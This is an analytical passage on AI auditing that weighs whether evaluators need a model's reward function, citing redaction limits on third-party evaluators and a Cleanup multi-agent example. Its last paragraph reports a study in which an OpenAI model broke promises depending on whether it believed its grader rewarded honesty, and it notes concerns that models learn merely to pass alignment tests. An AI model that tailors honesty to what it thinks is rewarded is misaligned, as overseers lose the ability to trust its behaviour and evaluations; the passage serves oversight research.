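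Evaluators who can read a reward function may be unable to publish it. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers advance faster, and the details of a successful reward function could easily fit that description. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and Apollo Research cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it without OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent evidence.

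These evaluators may say how such restrictions affected their conclusions. METR, for example, lists which important evidence it could and could not discuss. A reader may therefore learn that an evaluator found no incentive for a certain behaviour without seeing the weights and comparison runs behind that finding. The comparison runs may also come from the developer, since retraining a large language model without one reward term takes far more compute than training another group of agents in Cleanup.

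Cotra (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, arguing that it is too early to rely on auditors because companies don't make standardised safety claims that anyone could verify, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. She adds that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to do well on alignment tests. Access to the training data and the reward would help with this last problem, because an auditor could check whether training included similar tests.

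### Whether the origin of behaviour matters

Someone who wants to use the Cleanup agents might reply that only their behaviour counts, so if the river stays clean, it makes no practical difference whether a guilt penalty or varied partners taught the agents to clean it. Work on documentation partly supports this view. Gilbert and colleagues focus more on how people use learned models and how the models behave than on the closed process of developing them, because a system's effects can change after release.

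Under familiar conditions, an auditor can largely rely on past behaviour to predict what the agents will do, without knowing the reward. Suppose the agents cleaned in all 200 recorded episodes. If future episodes use the same map, partners and rules, and the policies no longer change, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the agents will fail to clean in fewer than about 1.5 per cent of them. That estimate is the same for both populations, and reading the reward code wouldn't improve it much.

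Under new conditions, knowing how the two populations were trained leads to different predictions for each, even though their recordings are the same. Suppose the user replaces some of the agents with machines that clean regularly whatever the others do. If the agents in population B had been cleaning to keep their partners cleaning, they would now have a reason to stop. Those in population A would have less to gain from stopping, because their guilt penalty reduces the value of an apple eaten while ahead of everyone else to only about 0.16.

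Testing the agents directly with the new machines would give the user better evidence than a prediction from the reward, but nobody can test every situation in advance. Knowing how the agents were trained helps the auditor choose the situations in which they are most likely to behave differently, such as when population B is paired with unconditional partners.

The OpenAI model studied by Højmark and colleagues shows how much this choice can matter. Even a long record of how rarely the model broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty would have been a poor guide to how it behaved when it believed the opposite. The researchers found the difference because they suspected that training had taught the model to do what its grader rewarded, so they designed a test that varied what the grader rewarded.
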